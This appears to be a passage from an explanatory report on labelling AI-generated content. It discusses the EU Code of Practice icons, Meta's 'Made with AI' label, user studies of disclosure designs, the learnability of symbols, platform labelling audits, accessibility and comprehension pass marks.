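Most people do not use these words as precisely as the standard does. Researchers including Michael Wogalter and Clayton Silver have asked people how much danger such words suggest. People generally rank DANGER highest but see little difference between WARNING and CAUTION, so the three official levels work more like two.

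People can't tell from the words WARNING and CAUTION alone that the first means a possible death and the second a possible bruise. Someone who sees CAUTION on a ladder also has no WARNING label beside it to compare. "AI-assisted" and "AI-modified" could cause the same trouble, because their everyday meanings overlap and viewers would usually see only one at a time.

Levels of AI use are also harder to rank than levels of danger. A death is clearly worse than a bruise, but AI can do most of the work on a picture without changing what it shows, or change a tiny part of it and reverse its meaning.

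### How the EU's split became optional

In December 2025, the experts drafting the EU's Code wanted every label to show one of two levels. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, defined them as follows:

- **Fully AI-generated** content comes entirely from the AI system, "without human authored authentic content". An example is a video made from a prompt.
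- **AI-assisted** content mixes human and AI work, and the AI's part affects the meaning, the factual accuracy, the emotional tone or something else that could make the content seem authentic when it is not.

The list of AI-assisted content included replacing a face or voice, removing an object, summarising a person's text, and applying beauty filters that change someone's apparent age. It also included small changes with large effects, such as removing background noise so that an interviewee seems to be somewhere else.

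The drafters wanted the two levels to show "the granularity of the deceitful elements", but the levels measured how much of the content AI had made. A politician's face on another person's body would have been "AI-assisted", while a harmless picture of an invented street would have been "fully AI-generated". Viewers who took the levels as degrees of deception would have been more suspicious of the street. The word "assisted" also makes AI sound like a helper, which is an odd way to describe its role in a forgery.

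The March draft made the words optional. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes, reports that the final Code of June 2026 removed the compulsory categories. The Code only encourages words such as "generated" or "modified", and concentrates on how labels should look and where they should go.

The split survives in the three optional icons, for which the European Commission gives these definitions:

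| Icon | When to use it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | AI was involved in creating a deepfake or a published text, or the publisher adds its own words or a second layer of details | A deepfake video with the words "voices generated with" before the icon |
| "AI + GENERATED" | AI made all of the content, with no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from the prompt | Deepfake videos of politicians, AI-composed music, AI-generated news summaries |
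| "AI + MODIFIED" | AI changed part of something that people had already made, which turned it into a deepfake or a text on a matter of public interest | A photograph with a politician's face swapped in, an empty apartment that AI has furnished |

The line between AI-assisted and fully generated content is unstable. In December, a summary of a person's text counted as AI-assisted, but in June the European Commission listed news summaries as fully generated. Both choices are defensible, because AI may write every sentence of a news summary while a journalist supplies every fact. A reader who sees "GENERATED" cannot tell which of the two the publisher meant.

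The definitions also leave a gap between the two longer icons. Suppose AI generates a picture of a living room and a designer pastes in a photograph of a real lamp. "GENERATED" does not fit because the picture contains a human-created element, and "MODIFIED" does not fit well because AI did not change an existing photograph of the room. That leaves the plain "AI" icon, which does not show how much AI was involved.

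"GENERATED" also covers both who did the work and whether anyone supervised it, which a reader could want to know separately. An article that AI wrote entirely may have had a careful editor, while one that AI only shortened may have had none.

### Four hard cases

The share of the work that AI did often doesn't match how much it changed the meaning. The table applies the European Commission's definitions to four cases.

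| Case | What AI did | Effect on the meaning | Icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swapped in a real photograph | Changed a small area | Very large | "AI + MODIFIED" |
| Automatic enhancement | May have changed every pixel | Usually none | Usually no icon |
| Translated article | Wrote every word, added no facts | None if the translation is right | Unclear |
| Human draft rewritten by AI | Wrote much of the wording | Small or large | "AI + MODIFIED", or none if a person reviews it afterwards |

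The European Commission uses a face swap as an example of "MODIFIED", so the choice of icon is easy, but the word does not show how serious the change is. If AI replaces a face that fills 400 by 400 pixels of a 4,000 by 3,000 photograph, it has changed about 1.3% of the picture. A new sky might replace half of the picture and matter to nobody. Both pictures would be "modified", and an icon that showed a percentage would make the face swap look more trustworthy.

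Many cameras and editing programs enhance pictures automatically. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 treat many such changes as standard editing, including reducing noise, removing dust spots and red eyes, levelling the horizon, blurring faces and colourising black-and-white pictures. Changing someone's skin colour or body shape goes beyond standard editing, as does extreme lightening that alters a picture's message.

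These examples come from the rules on machine-readable marks, but the test for the visible label, whether the picture is a deepfake, will often give the same answer. An estate agent who uses AI to brighten a gloomy bedroom a little would need neither the mark nor the label. If the same tool brightened the wall until a damp stain disappeared, the picture would give buyers a false impression of the apartment and would probably need a label.

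A newspaper might run a reporter's article through a translation program and publish the result unread. AI produced all the wording of the translation, but the facts and opinions are the reporter's. The European Commission exempts AI translations from the hidden marks, along with spelling corrections and minor stylistic polishing. That exemption covers the companies that provide the software, so it is uncertain whether the newspaper has to add a visible label. "GENERATED" would wrongly suggest that no reporter was involved, and "MODIFIED" might suggest that AI had altered the story. "Translated with AI" would be clear, and would also alert readers to the most likely errors, such as a missing "not".

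When AI rewrites a draft, whether the text needs a label depends on how much the AI changed and when. Correcting the grammar does not count as a substantial change, but changing the style, structure and meaning does. The exception for reviewed text applies only if an editor checks the text after the rewriting. Two newspapers could therefore publish the same words, one with a label because its editor checked the text before the AI rewrote it, and one without because its editor checked it afterwards.

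Sekwenz (2026), who studies platform regulation at TU Delft, found the same difficulty when she analysed the March draft in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* She argues that whether AI materially changed what the content communicates matters more than whether someone used AI. She concludes that her borderline cases (beauty filters, AI-generated captions, extended backgrounds and face swaps) need finer categories than "real" and "fake".

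Finer categories would help only if they were based on how much AI changed the content's meaning. If publishers chose between "slightly modified" and "heavily modified" by the size of the area changed, a face swap would still get the same label as the removal of a dust spot. But if they judged the effect on meaning, they would be grading how misleading their own content is, and they have a reason to be lenient.

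### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In the spring of 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began to label posts "Made with AI", relying partly on signals that editing programs write into picture files. Small corrections could produce those signals, as could generating a whole picture, so the label also appeared on photographs that people had only retouched.

After photographers complained, Meta changed its label's wording in July 2024 to "AI info", which people could click for an explanation. That September, it kept the label visible on pictures that AI had generated but moved it into the post's menu for pictures that AI had only edited. A January 2026 review of platform labels still lists "AI info" with details that people can expand.

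Meta's label "Made with AI" was misleading on a retouched photograph. Its replacement, "AI info", is harder to object to because it is accurate for almost anything, including a picture generated entirely by AI. However, it doesn't show how much AI was involved.

Moving the label into the menu shows the degree of AI use, but only to people who know the rule. Everyone else sees a post without a label and may take it for an untouched photograph. The rule also sorts posts by the amount of AI use, so a face swap could end up with its label in the menu while a generated cartoon kept a visible one. A menu label would not be enough for a business in the EU that posts a deepfake, because the European Commission lets people who must label a deepfake rely on a platform's labelling tool only if the tool gives a clear and distinguishable disclosure.

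Meta's experience also shows that more detailed labels need more detailed information about each picture. If the software records only that someone used an AI tool, the platform has no way to distinguish removing a dust spot from removing a person. Even labels that viewers understand could therefore be wrong on thousands of posts.

Platforms have made many such errors with other labels. Sekwenz cites an analysis of TikTok's warning labels on COVID-19 videos. Of the videos the researchers checked by hand, 37.3% had a label although their information was harmless, and another 7.7% contained harmful or misleading information but had no label. Choosing between several levels of AI use would be harder than deciding whether a video needs a general warning, so the error rate could well be higher. The December draft therefore asked publishers to let people report wrong labels and to correct them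 without undue delay.

### Pictures of who did what

A larger graphic could show how a person and an AI system divided the work. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, asked ten designers and design researchers to invent ways to do this for news articles. The participants produced 69 ideas, 29 static and 40 interactive. Some showed proportions with pie charts, bars, percentages or stamps, and others showed the steps of the work and who did each.

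The researchers built four of the ideas:

- **Text.** A short paragraph names the AI model and describes what it and the journalist did.
- **Role-based timeline.** Icons of a person and a robot appear in the order in which they worked, with a short explanation under each.
- **Task-based timeline.** Five icons stand for the stages of making an article, and a sparkle marks where AI took part. Details appear when the reader points at an icon.
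- **Chatbot.** Readers choose from a menu of questions about what the AI model and the journalist did.

In a laboratory, 32 people aged 22 to 72 read two news articles, each in a mainly human and a mainly AI version. For the mainly human version, ChatGPT wrote a new headline and made small changes to a BBC article. For the mainly AI version, it received only the headline and wrote about 400 words. Each person saw all four versions with all four designs, 16 combinations, and judged how much of the work AI had done.

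People could usually tell mainly human articles from mainly AI ones with every design, but both timelines shifted their judgements. For mainly human articles, the role-based timeline made people think AI had done more. The odds of an answer further towards AI were about five times as high as with the chatbot and nearly four times as high as with the text. For mainly AI articles, the task-based timeline made people think the journalist had done more. The odds of an answer further towards AI were two and a half to three times as high with the text or the chatbot as with this timeline.

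The evidence is stronger for the first shift than for the second. All these estimates are rough because they come from only 32 participants, and the factor of five could plausibly be anything from 1.4 to 19. For the task-based timeline, the published ranges include no effect, although the accompanying significance tests suggest there is one.

The role-based timeline probably misled people because its robot icon took up as much room as the person, even if the AI had only written a headline. One participant said it suggested the roles were divided "half half", and that people had to read the text to learn otherwise. Figures of equal size suggest equal contributions, whether or not the designer intends that. A small "AI" mark that showed a person next to a robot would have the same weakness, with no room for explanatory text.

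In both kinds of article, the same design also made people think AI had played a larger part in checking the facts, which could encourage misplaced trust.

People still rated the role-based timeline as clearer and easier to understand than the text. Kusters and colleagues conclude that the text communicated the collaboration least effectively, and it did score lowest for showing the steps of the work. But the four designs did not differ significantly on whether people felt they knew who had contributed what, and the text produced neither of the two distortions. It may therefore have been one of the better designs for showing how much AI did.

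All four designs had a better chance in the laboratory than they would on a website, because participants sat at a 25-inch screen, knew they were evaluating the graphics, and had to answer questions about each one. None of the designs would fit in the corner of a photograph.

### Does more detail reduce trust?

If a symbol cannot show the degree of AI use, a sentence or a paragraph could. Publishers may hesitate to add one because they fear that more detail will make readers trust them less. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested this with 40 people at a research institute.

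Participants first read four news articles without any notice about AI. One group then read eight more with a one-line notice at the top, and the other group read eight with a detailed notice. ChatGPT had worked on all the articles, making small changes to some and writing most of the text in others. For the lightly edited articles, the one-line notice mentioned that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process". The detailed notice listed the steps in which AI had helped, added that a journalist had reviewed and approved the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

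The researchers left out six of the 40 participants (15%) who had not noticed or read the notice in at least one session. The instructions had told everyone to read it, the room was quiet, and the notice was a line of text directly above the article. The table gives the results for the other 34.

| Measure | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (3 to 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
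| Trust in the news outlet (3 to 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Asked to see the source of an article | 31% | 42% | 46% |

Only the detailed notice lowered trust, and only in lifestyle articles; trust in political articles hardly changed. Subscriptions fell more, but the overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant for articles written mostly by AI, where 22% of people shown the detailed notice would have subscribed.

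People asked for sources more often when they saw either kind of notice. The researchers had planned to treat this as a sign of distrust, but in interviews 22 people said they had been interested in the topic, and fewer mentioned trust. A notice that leads readers to look at the source may be working as intended.

This is weak evidence that detail in itself reduces trust. The experiment had only 34 participants, and everyone read the articles without a notice first, so boredom or practice could explain part of the change. On the lightly edited articles, the notices also differed in content: the one-line notice mentioned only editing, while the detailed one also mentioned structuring the content and suggesting fact checks. Readers of the detailed notice may have trusted the article less because they learned that AI had done more. If so, the notice was informing them about the degree of AI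 use, which is the purpose of a graded label.

Twenty-two people preferred the detailed notice, 11 preferred the single line, and one said it depended on how much AI had done. Those who preferred the detailed notice liked its clear account of what AI had done, the address for reporting errors and the assurance that a person had approved the article. Others found it too long for a phone and compared it to the cookie notices that people accept without reading.

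*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) argues that one-line and long notices both have drawbacks. With a one-line notice, readers know that AI was involved but not how, so they may search the article for traces of it. With a long notice, readers may scroll past it and assume that the outlet is open about its work because it has one. The paper warns that long notices could then work like *dark patterns*, designs that steer people against their own interests.

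A plain "AI" icon doesn't show which part of an image is artificial. A buyer who sees it on a photograph of an apartment may examine the floor, the windows and the view for signs of AI when only the sofa is artificial. The label "Furniture added with AI" would tell her where AI was used.

### Why the marks need a joint test

People can understand each mark in a set fairly well and still confuse the marks with one another. A *confusion table* shows this, with a row for each mark people saw and a column for each meaning they gave it. **The numbers below are invented**, not results for the EU icons.

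| Mark shown | "AI made all of it" | "AI changed part of it" | "AI was involved, but I can't tell how much" | Other or "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI + GENERATED" | **95%** | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| "AI + MODIFIED" | 6% | **90%** | 2% | 2% |
| "AI" | 22% | 5% | **70%** | 3% |

The correct answers, in bold, average 85%, which is the American pass mark for safety symbols. But three in ten people misread the plain "AI" mark, and most of them thought AI had made everything. A regulator who looked only at the average would miss this and accept the set.

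The average also gives all three marks equal weight. Suppose publishers prefer the short, plain mark and put it on 80 of every 100 labelled pictures, with each of the other marks on ten. The share of correct readings then falls from 85% to 74.5%. In about 28 of every 100 readings, people would conclude that AI made the whole picture (17.6 from the plain mark, 9.5 from "GENERATED" and 0.6 from "MODIFIED"). Only "GENERATED" supports that conclusion, so roughly two thirds of these readings would be unjustified, although people understood "GENERATED" almost perfectly.

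This could easily happen with the EU icons, because the plain "AI" icon is correct in nearly every case. Publishers can always use it if they don't want to decide between "GENERATED" and "MODIFIED", or if they fear that "GENERATED" will put people off. If honest publishers who made small changes use "MODIFIED" to reassure people, the pictures with the plain icon will more often be heavily altered, and viewers who notice this might have some reason to suspect heavy AI use when they see it.

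An ordinary comprehension test would miss some of these confusions. A person who sees only "AI + MODIFIED" may correctly answer that AI changed the picture without knowing that a separate mark exists for pictures made entirely by AI. A person who has seen both marks can use the contrast. Testers therefore need some groups that see a single mark, as people do when they first encounter it, and others that see the whole set on different pictures, as regular users of a platform do. They should compare the two results, because seeing the whole set could make the longer icons clearer but leave the plain one as unclear as before.

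ISO's list of excluded functions would be useful here. Each mark's list should include the meanings of the other marks, so "AI made the whole picture" is an excluded function of "MODIFIED". Testers should also include a picture without any mark, because people will draw conclusions from that too.

On a small phone screen, the two longer icons may also look like the same grey bar, because both put "AI" next to a word of similar length ("GENERATED" has nine letters and "MODIFIED" has eight).

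### Two levels, several levels or a second layer

Current evidence supports showing at most two levels of AI involvement, "generated" and "modified". People who know these ordinary words can apply the difference to most pictures without training. In the EU's user test, icons with words did better than the plain icon, which gives some support for adding the words, although the test does not show that people told the two apart. In the apartment example, a buyer who reads "modified" can infer that the apartment probably exists, which she could not infer from "AI" alone.

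A two-level symbol does not show what AI modified, which is often more useful for a decision than how much it modified. Someone choosing a home from photos would accept an added sofa more readily than an added window, but "modified" covers both. Two levels therefore work best as a rough first guide, with a few more words wherever the change could affect what someone does.

A scale with several levels would seem more precise than publishers could make it. Three participants in the study by Prajod and colleagues wanted further details, such as the percentage of the research that AI had done, but there is no agreed way to calculate such a figure. If a journalist spends three days on interviews and AI turns the notes into an article in ten seconds, AI has done nearly all the writing but only a tiny share of the total work. The publisher could defend either "90% AI" or "1% AI" and choose whichever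 looked better.

Adding levels also adds boundaries at which a publisher can misclassify content, from one boundary with two levels to four with five. Viewers would have to learn all five marks, including some they rarely saw. The history of WARNING and CAUTION suggests that many would soon treat neighbouring levels as the same.

A symbol doesn't have to show everything if people can open a second layer with the details. The December draft called for an icon that people could tap to learn exactly what AI had generated or changed. In the apartment listing, this layer could show the empty room and a list of the added furniture. In the study by Prajod and colleagues, 15 of the 34 participants, including 8 of the 11 who preferred a single line, suggested a short notice that people could open for more details.

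People who want details may not open them. In the experiment by Kusters and colleagues, 9 of the 32 participants did not notice that they could point at the task-based timeline for more information, even though they were there to evaluate it. Few people discovered the information behind the AdChoices icon. The details behind a symbol are also lost when someone prints the picture or posts a screenshot of it.

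According to Freshfields, the final Code accounts for this by requiring labels that people can recognise immediately, without tapping anything. Details in the second layer can therefore add to the first message but cannot replace it. The estate agent would be safest putting "Furniture added with AI" on the photograph itself, with the picture of the empty room one tap away. Buyers who never tap would still know to ignore the furniture when they judge the apartment.

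## Can people be taught an AI symbol, and will they see it often enough?

People can learn symbols they could not have guessed, so an AI mark that does badly in a first comprehension test might still succeed later. For that to happen, someone has to explain the mark, and people then have to see it often, with the same meaning each time.

### A symbol chosen to mean nothing

In the 1960s, American laboratories had no common sign for infectious material. The Army used an inverted blue triangle, the Navy used a pink rectangle, and postal rules called for a white staff and snake on violet. *The Biohazard Warning Symbol* (Shea, 2025) describes how the Dow Chemical Company came to replace these signs. The US National Cancer Institute had hired Dow to study the risks in such laboratories, and Charles Baldwin, the engineer in charge, concluded that using so many different signs was itself a danger.

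Baldwin wanted a shape that was "memorable and meaningless", so that people would remember it without connecting it to anything else. The team, which included Robert Runkle of the Institute, wanted the symbol to be:

- striking
- unique and unambiguous
- quick to recognise and easy to recall
- easy to stencil
- symmetrical, so that it looked the same from every angle
- acceptable to people of different ethnic backgrounds

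Dow's artists drew more than 40 designs, and the team tested six. They showed these to 300 people together with 18 familiar designs, such as a dollar sign and the Chevrolet logo, and asked what each one meant. The design now used for biohazards got the fewest guesses. A week later, the same people saw 60 symbols, including the original 24, and said which ones they remembered. The biohazard design was one of the two with the top scores. Baldwin and Runkle presented it in *Science* in 1967. ANSI adopted it in 1969 and ISO in 1986.

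The test showed that people could still recognise the shape after a week, but not whether they would remember its meaning, because the test did not involve learning it. By 1982, the biohazard symbol had been an American standard for 13 years, yet none of the factory workers who saw it in the test by Collins and colleagues could fully explain it. As a teenager, Shea knew the symbol from the hardcore band Biohazard and assumed that his doctor was a fan, because stickers of it were all over the office. Baldwin disliked such uses and sent an angry letter to the organiser of a seminar on biohazards who had given participants neckties covered in the symbol.

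The letters "AI" would fail several of Baldwin's criteria. They are easy to stencil, but they are not unique, and they read correctly from only one side. They also already have a meaning, which helps people guess what the mark is for but makes it harder to teach them a more specific meaning. Someone who thinks of "AI" as a chatbot has to learn that on a picture it refers to how the picture was made.

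### What a short explanation can do

*Symbol Training in Past 40 Years* (Ng and Chan, 2007) reviews research on teaching people what symbols mean. In one experiment it describes, Lesch (2003) taught 92 people 41 product warning symbols. Some people saw each symbol with only a short label giving its meaning. Others also got a sentence explaining the hazard, or a short story about an accident caused by ignoring the symbol. All three methods improved understanding and memory, but the label alone worked best and the accident story worst. The stories may have been too long to remember for so many symbols.

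After the training, people aged 18 to 35 gave correct answers 88% of the time and those aged 50 to 67 did so 68% of the time, according to *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall*. When Lesch ran a similar study in 2008, the scores were 43% and 41%. Training improved understanding that time too, but explaining a symbol does not guarantee that most people will know it afterwards.

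Wogalter and colleagues taught 60 students 40 safety and medicine symbols in 1997. Scores improved most on the symbols that had been hardest to guess. Adding an explanation to the label made no difference. Some of the students took the test again six months later, and their scores were fairly stable.

*Pictograms for safer medication handling by health care workers* gives the most detailed figures on what people remember after several weeks. Researchers tested 66 nursing students in Poland on nine symbols for handling medicines safely, and 78.3% of the students' first guesses were correct. The researchers then explained the symbols and asked the students to rate how well each drawing matched its meaning. Four weeks later, 99.5% of the answers were correct. For the hardest symbol, "concentrated electrolyte formulation", correct answers rose from 31.8% to 95.5%.

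Ng and Chan discuss comparing such gains by the *gain ratio*, the actual improvement divided by the largest possible improvement. The ratio was (99.5 − 78.3) / (100 − 78.3), or 98%, for all nine symbols together. For the hardest symbol, which most of the students had misread at first, it was (95.5 − 31.8) / (100 − 31.8), or 93%.

Almost all of them (93.9%) recognised what was in the drawing on that symbol, but about half thought it meant only that the medicine contained an electrolyte. They missed that the electrolyte was concentrated, which is what makes the medicine dangerous. People could similarly recognise the letters "AI" on the apartment photograph but miss that AI had only modified it. The Polish results suggest that a single explanation could correct this.

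The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking the same test twice. Chan and Ng divided 60 people into four groups, taught three of the groups 26 Chinese industrial safety signs by different methods, and left the fourth untrained. Every trained group improved more than the untrained one. The best method was to ask people what each sign meant and then correct them. A social media app could copy this by asking new users what the AI mark means and then showing them the answer.

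Nursing students have a professional reason to remember such symbols, and they learned them in a classroom. Most people who see an AI mark will be paying attention to something else, but they would have only one to three marks to learn, compared with Lesch's 41.

In the malaria test study, *Assessment of the knowledge of graphical symbols*, 94.1% of the laboratory staff in Cuba understood the biohazard symbol, compared with 8.0% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Cuban staff's recent training may explain the difference, but they also had more work experience, with a median of 18.5 years compared with 4.5 years for the Congolese staff.

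### Learning without a teacher

The public gets no formal teaching on symbols, so people have to learn what a symbol means by seeing it in use. One example is the black triangle that the EU puts on the information for medicines that regulators are monitoring especially closely. In a survey with 2,918 responses, people had to explain the message that accompanies the triangle. *What are the patients' and health care professionals' understanding and behaviors* reports that 48% of those who had seen the triangle before understood the message correctly, compared with 24% of those who had not.

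This does not prove that seeing the triangle doubled understanding. Pharmacists, for example, probably see the triangle more often but also know more about monitoring, and they did best, with 45% correct against 30% for the general public. Even among people who had seen the triangle, fewer than half answered correctly. Many of those who misunderstood it thought that the medicine was toxic or had more side effects than other medicines. They mistook a notice about monitoring for a judgment of the product, much as some people take an AI label to mean "false".

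The record of the AdChoices icon is also discouraging, since more Europeans came to recognise it but few learned what it was for. The EU icons with "GENERATED" or "MODIFIED" have an advantage over the one with only two letters, because people see the letters with a short label each time, the method that worked best in Lesch's experiment.

### Do people notice the mark?

People cannot learn from a mark they do not notice. Few people remembered the phrase in the AdChoices experiment, and some readers in the study by Prajod and colleagues missed a notice they had been told to read. Such tests can underestimate how many people notice something, because some may see it and then forget it. Eye tracking, which records where people look, could distinguish forgetting from not noticing, but the evidence on labels in social media feeds comes mainly from interviews.

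For *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 sighted people and 13 who were blind or had low vision. The participants shared their screens while looking at selected pictures, videos and sound recordings on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Both groups often overlooked the platforms' AI labels. They paid more attention to titles, descriptions, hashtags and comments, which were easier to see and more familiar.

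The interviews don't measure what share of people miss a label. But these participants knew the study was about AI content, so people scrolling for fun probably miss the labels more often. The finding also suggests an easy improvement, such as an estate agent writing "Furniture added with AI" in the listing's title as well as on the photograph.

Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, signatories must place the mark where people recognise it immediately, without tapping anything or paying sustained attention. It must be part of the content or be displayed over it, for example in the top right corner of a picture, with enough space between it and any other text or buttons. For text, it can go near the headline. The mark works only if people can make it out at the size at which they see it, which ISO's test of perceptual quality could check.

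A mark is easier to miss in a video, because people may start watching in the middle or see only a screenshot or short clip. The Code requires signatories to show the mark at the beginning and after interruptions such as advertisements, and to repeat it at regular intervals where possible. It encourages them to show the mark throughout, but sets no minimum time on screen or maximum interval between repeats.

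How long a mark stays on screen affects how often it appears in screenshots and clips. Suppose a broadcaster shows the mark for the first five seconds of every minute. A screenshot from a random moment then has a 5 in 60 chance (8%) of including it. A random 15-second clip has a 20 in 60 chance (33%) of including at least part of it, because the clip can start during those five seconds or in the 15 seconds before them. A small mark that stayed on screen would appear in every screenshot and clip unless someone cropped it out.

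### Different marks on different platforms

People learn a symbol more easily when it is used consistently, which is why Baldwin wanted to replace the laboratories' homemade signs. On social media, the AI label's position and the rules for using it vary by platform. The table shows what Ide and colleagues found in the platforms' policies in 2025.

| Platform | Where the label appeared | What creators had to label |
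|---|---|---|
| YouTube | In the video's description | Realistic people and scenes, altered real events or places |
| TikTok | Under the username or description | Realistic images, sound and video |
| Instagram | Under the creator's name or in the three-dot menu | Realistic sound and video, but not images |

A person who learned to look for the label under the creator's name on Instagram would have missed it on YouTube. Both places are outside the picture, but the Code's signatories have to put their marks on the picture itself. An agent who posts a video tour of the furnished apartment would therefore be safer adding the EU icon to the video than relying on the platform's label.

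*Drowning in AI Slop* describes a June 2025 audit by the research group AI Forensics, which found that Instagram's website did not show the platform's AI labels. Someone who saw a labelled picture on a phone would have found no label when they opened the same picture on a computer.

In January 2026, X had no AI labels of its own, apart from the notes that users can add to posts. By the summer, X, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube were all applying labels automatically, but their designs and rules still differ substantially. The Code encourages platforms to offer the EU icon or an equivalent when people upload content. If they did, the labels would at least share the letters "AI", and people could learn one mark instead of four.

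### How much AI content carries a label

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, requires the largest ones to reduce serious risks to things like elections and public health. It lists prominent marks on deepfakes as one possible measure. The law does not require platforms to use them, although official guidance recommends them around elections, and it does not specify what the marks should look like.

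*Drowning in AI Slop* reports on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in the summer of 2026. Researchers at the universities of Maastricht and St. Gallen collected 10,722 recent posts from these platforms by searching for words related to AI and to the risks covered by the law. Experts then examined 500 of the posts by hand. The researchers also uploaded material from ten popular AI tools to see whether the platforms would label it.

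The deepfakes that the experts identified on the risky topics had a median of 160,000 views, and the platforms had labelled only 33% of them. In the upload test, the platforms labelled 61% of the material, although it carried the standard hidden signals that identify it as AI-made. They also commonly removed these signals after the upload, so a file downloaded and posted elsewhere would no longer have carried them.

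The table sets these results beside earlier audits, including one by Indicator, a publication about online deception, and one by a researcher named Kuipers.

| Audit | Content checked | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, June 2025 | AI posts among top search results | About half on TikTok, under a quarter on Instagram |
| Kuipers, 2025 | Posts with AI hashtags | 52% on YouTube, 38% on TikTok |
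| Indicator, 2026 | Test uploads from three companies' AI tools | About 50% on YouTube, about a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
| *Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026 | Test uploads from ten AI tools | 61% across four platforms |
| *Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026 | Deepfakes on risky topics | 33% across four platforms |

Coverage seems to be improving, but the audits used different samples and definitions, so the table does not show a reliable trend. The 33% figure needs caution because it leaves out creators who disclosed AI in other ways, such as in a caption. The experts counted realistic fakes made with other techniques, which the Digital Services Act also covers, so some of the unlabelled posts may not have needed an AI label. But the posts they counted were the ones where a label would have mattered most.

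The audit also took place before 2 December 2026, the deadline for older AI systems to start marking their output. More files should now carry signals that platforms can read, but the upload test suggests this will help only partly, since the platforms missed 39% of files that already had such signals.

### What people learn from missing labels

When a platform labels only some AI content, people can learn to assume that anything without a label is real. Each labelled picture they see reinforces their belief that the platform labels AI content, while an unlabelled fake that fools them doesn't weaken it, because they never find out that it was fake.

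How wrong they would be depends on how much of the content is AI-made and how much of that has a label. If *p* is the share of posts that are AI-made and *c* is the share of those that are labelled, the share of unlabelled posts that are AI-made is

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

AI Forensics found AI content in about 25% of top search results. If platforms labelled a third of it, 18% of the unlabelled posts would be AI-made. That share would fall to between 11% and 12% if they labelled 61%, and to about 3% if they labelled 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because they combine rates from different kinds of posts. They show that at current rates, a missing label is weak evidence that a post wasn't made with AI.

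The fakes that escape labelling are also likely to be the worst ones. Someone who wants to deceive can remove the hidden signals and will not add a label, while an honest estate agent will label a photo that shows a virtual sofa. If most labels come from honest people, viewers would distrust the agent's photo and trust the unlabelled forgery.

In experiments, labels have raised belief in unlabelled pictures only slightly. By the estimates of Pawelczyk and colleagues, this harm would cancel out the benefit of labels if there were about five unlabelled fakes for every labelled one. If 33% of fakes are labelled, there are two unlabelled fakes for every labelled one, so labels would still do more good than harm. Indicator measured 14% coverage on Instagram, which means about six unlabelled fakes for every labelled one, enough for the harm to outweigh the benefit. But participants in such experiments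 see labels for a few minutes, whereas people on social media could learn over years to trust unlabelled pictures.

Marking more AI pictures would help most, but platforms could also mention that many AI pictures lack the mark when they explain it. This would teach people better than "look for the AI label", which encourages them to take a missing label as a sign that a picture is not AI-made.

### People who cannot see the mark

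The blind and low-vision people Ide and colleagues interviewed relied mostly on sound and their usual assistive software to judge whether something was AI-made. They could not look for distorted faces or strange movements the way sighted participants did. The labels were hard for everyone to use because they were inconsistently placed and unclear, but blind people also encountered buttons and menus that their software could not read properly. Ide and colleagues cite a study in which misinformation warnings on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok did not work for 72.4% of visually impaired users because of poor accessibility and design.

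A mark inside the picture survives when someone saves or reposts it, but a screen reader may miss the mark because it reads text on the page. The estate agent therefore needs to put the disclosure both on the photograph and in the written description. Even then, blind users lose the disclosure if someone reposts only the picture.

The Code's accessibility measures include compatibility with screen readers, high contrast, audio descriptions, and cues for people who cannot hear a spoken notice. For example, a phone could vibrate before it plays a deepfake recording. People would have to learn what that vibration means, just as they have to learn a symbol, and phones already vibrate for many other reasons.

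Tests of an AI mark should therefore include blind people using their own software and settings. A test that shows everyone a printed icon would miss the most common problem for blind people, which is that the disclosure never reaches them.

### A sound for AI

The EU has no common sound for AI-made audio. The Commission's Code says only that an audio version of the icon "will also be developed" and leaves the work to a task force that signatories can choose to join.

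Until then, signatories must, where appropriate, follow the opening spoken notice with reminders during long or live recordings, at least after interruptions. If a screen is available, such as a car's display, they must also show a visual mark. Someone who turns on the radio halfway through an interview with a cloned voice may still have to wait for the next reminder.

Research on alarms suggests that a sound would be harder to learn than a spoken notice. *Designing informative warning signals* describes an experiment comparing warnings that imitated everyday sounds and objects with arbitrary ones. During training, people recognised the imitations more often and more quickly, even with only four warnings to learn. They still recognised the imitations more accurately while doing another task.

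Any tone for AI would be arbitrary, and arbitrary sounds work less well when listeners are busy with something else, such as driving or cooking. If every broadcaster invented its own tone, people would also have to learn several tones with the same meaning. A shared tone could become familiar if broadcasters played it just before the words "this voice was made with AI" for long enough, and dropped the words only after tests showed that listeners understood the tone alone.

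## What pass mark should an AI symbol have to meet?

The EU has set no numerical pass mark for AI symbols. Neither the European Commission's Code of Practice nor its guidelines on Article 50 specify what share of people must understand a label. Both texts apply only to the EU, so a regulator elsewhere or a standards body may have set a figure. Under ISO's general test method, the body that adopts a symbol sets the pass mark.

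A company that has not signed the Code has to show the authorities by other means that its label is clear. It could submit a comprehension test, but it would not know whether a score of 70% was enough. Signatories and their trade associations may publish good practices for their own sector, which could include a pass mark.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar question for nonprescription medicines. Its non-binding guide for manufacturers, *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), recommends choosing a target for each important message before the test, based on how serious a misunderstanding would be. A regulator could set targets for an AI symbol in the same way.

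### What a pass proves

Suppose 43 of 50 people (86%) understand a mark. That is above 85%, but another 50 people would probably get a slightly different score. A *95% confidence interval* gives a range of plausible values for the share of the whole population that understands the mark. If researchers repeated the test many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true share.

The *Wilson interval* is a version that works well for small samples:

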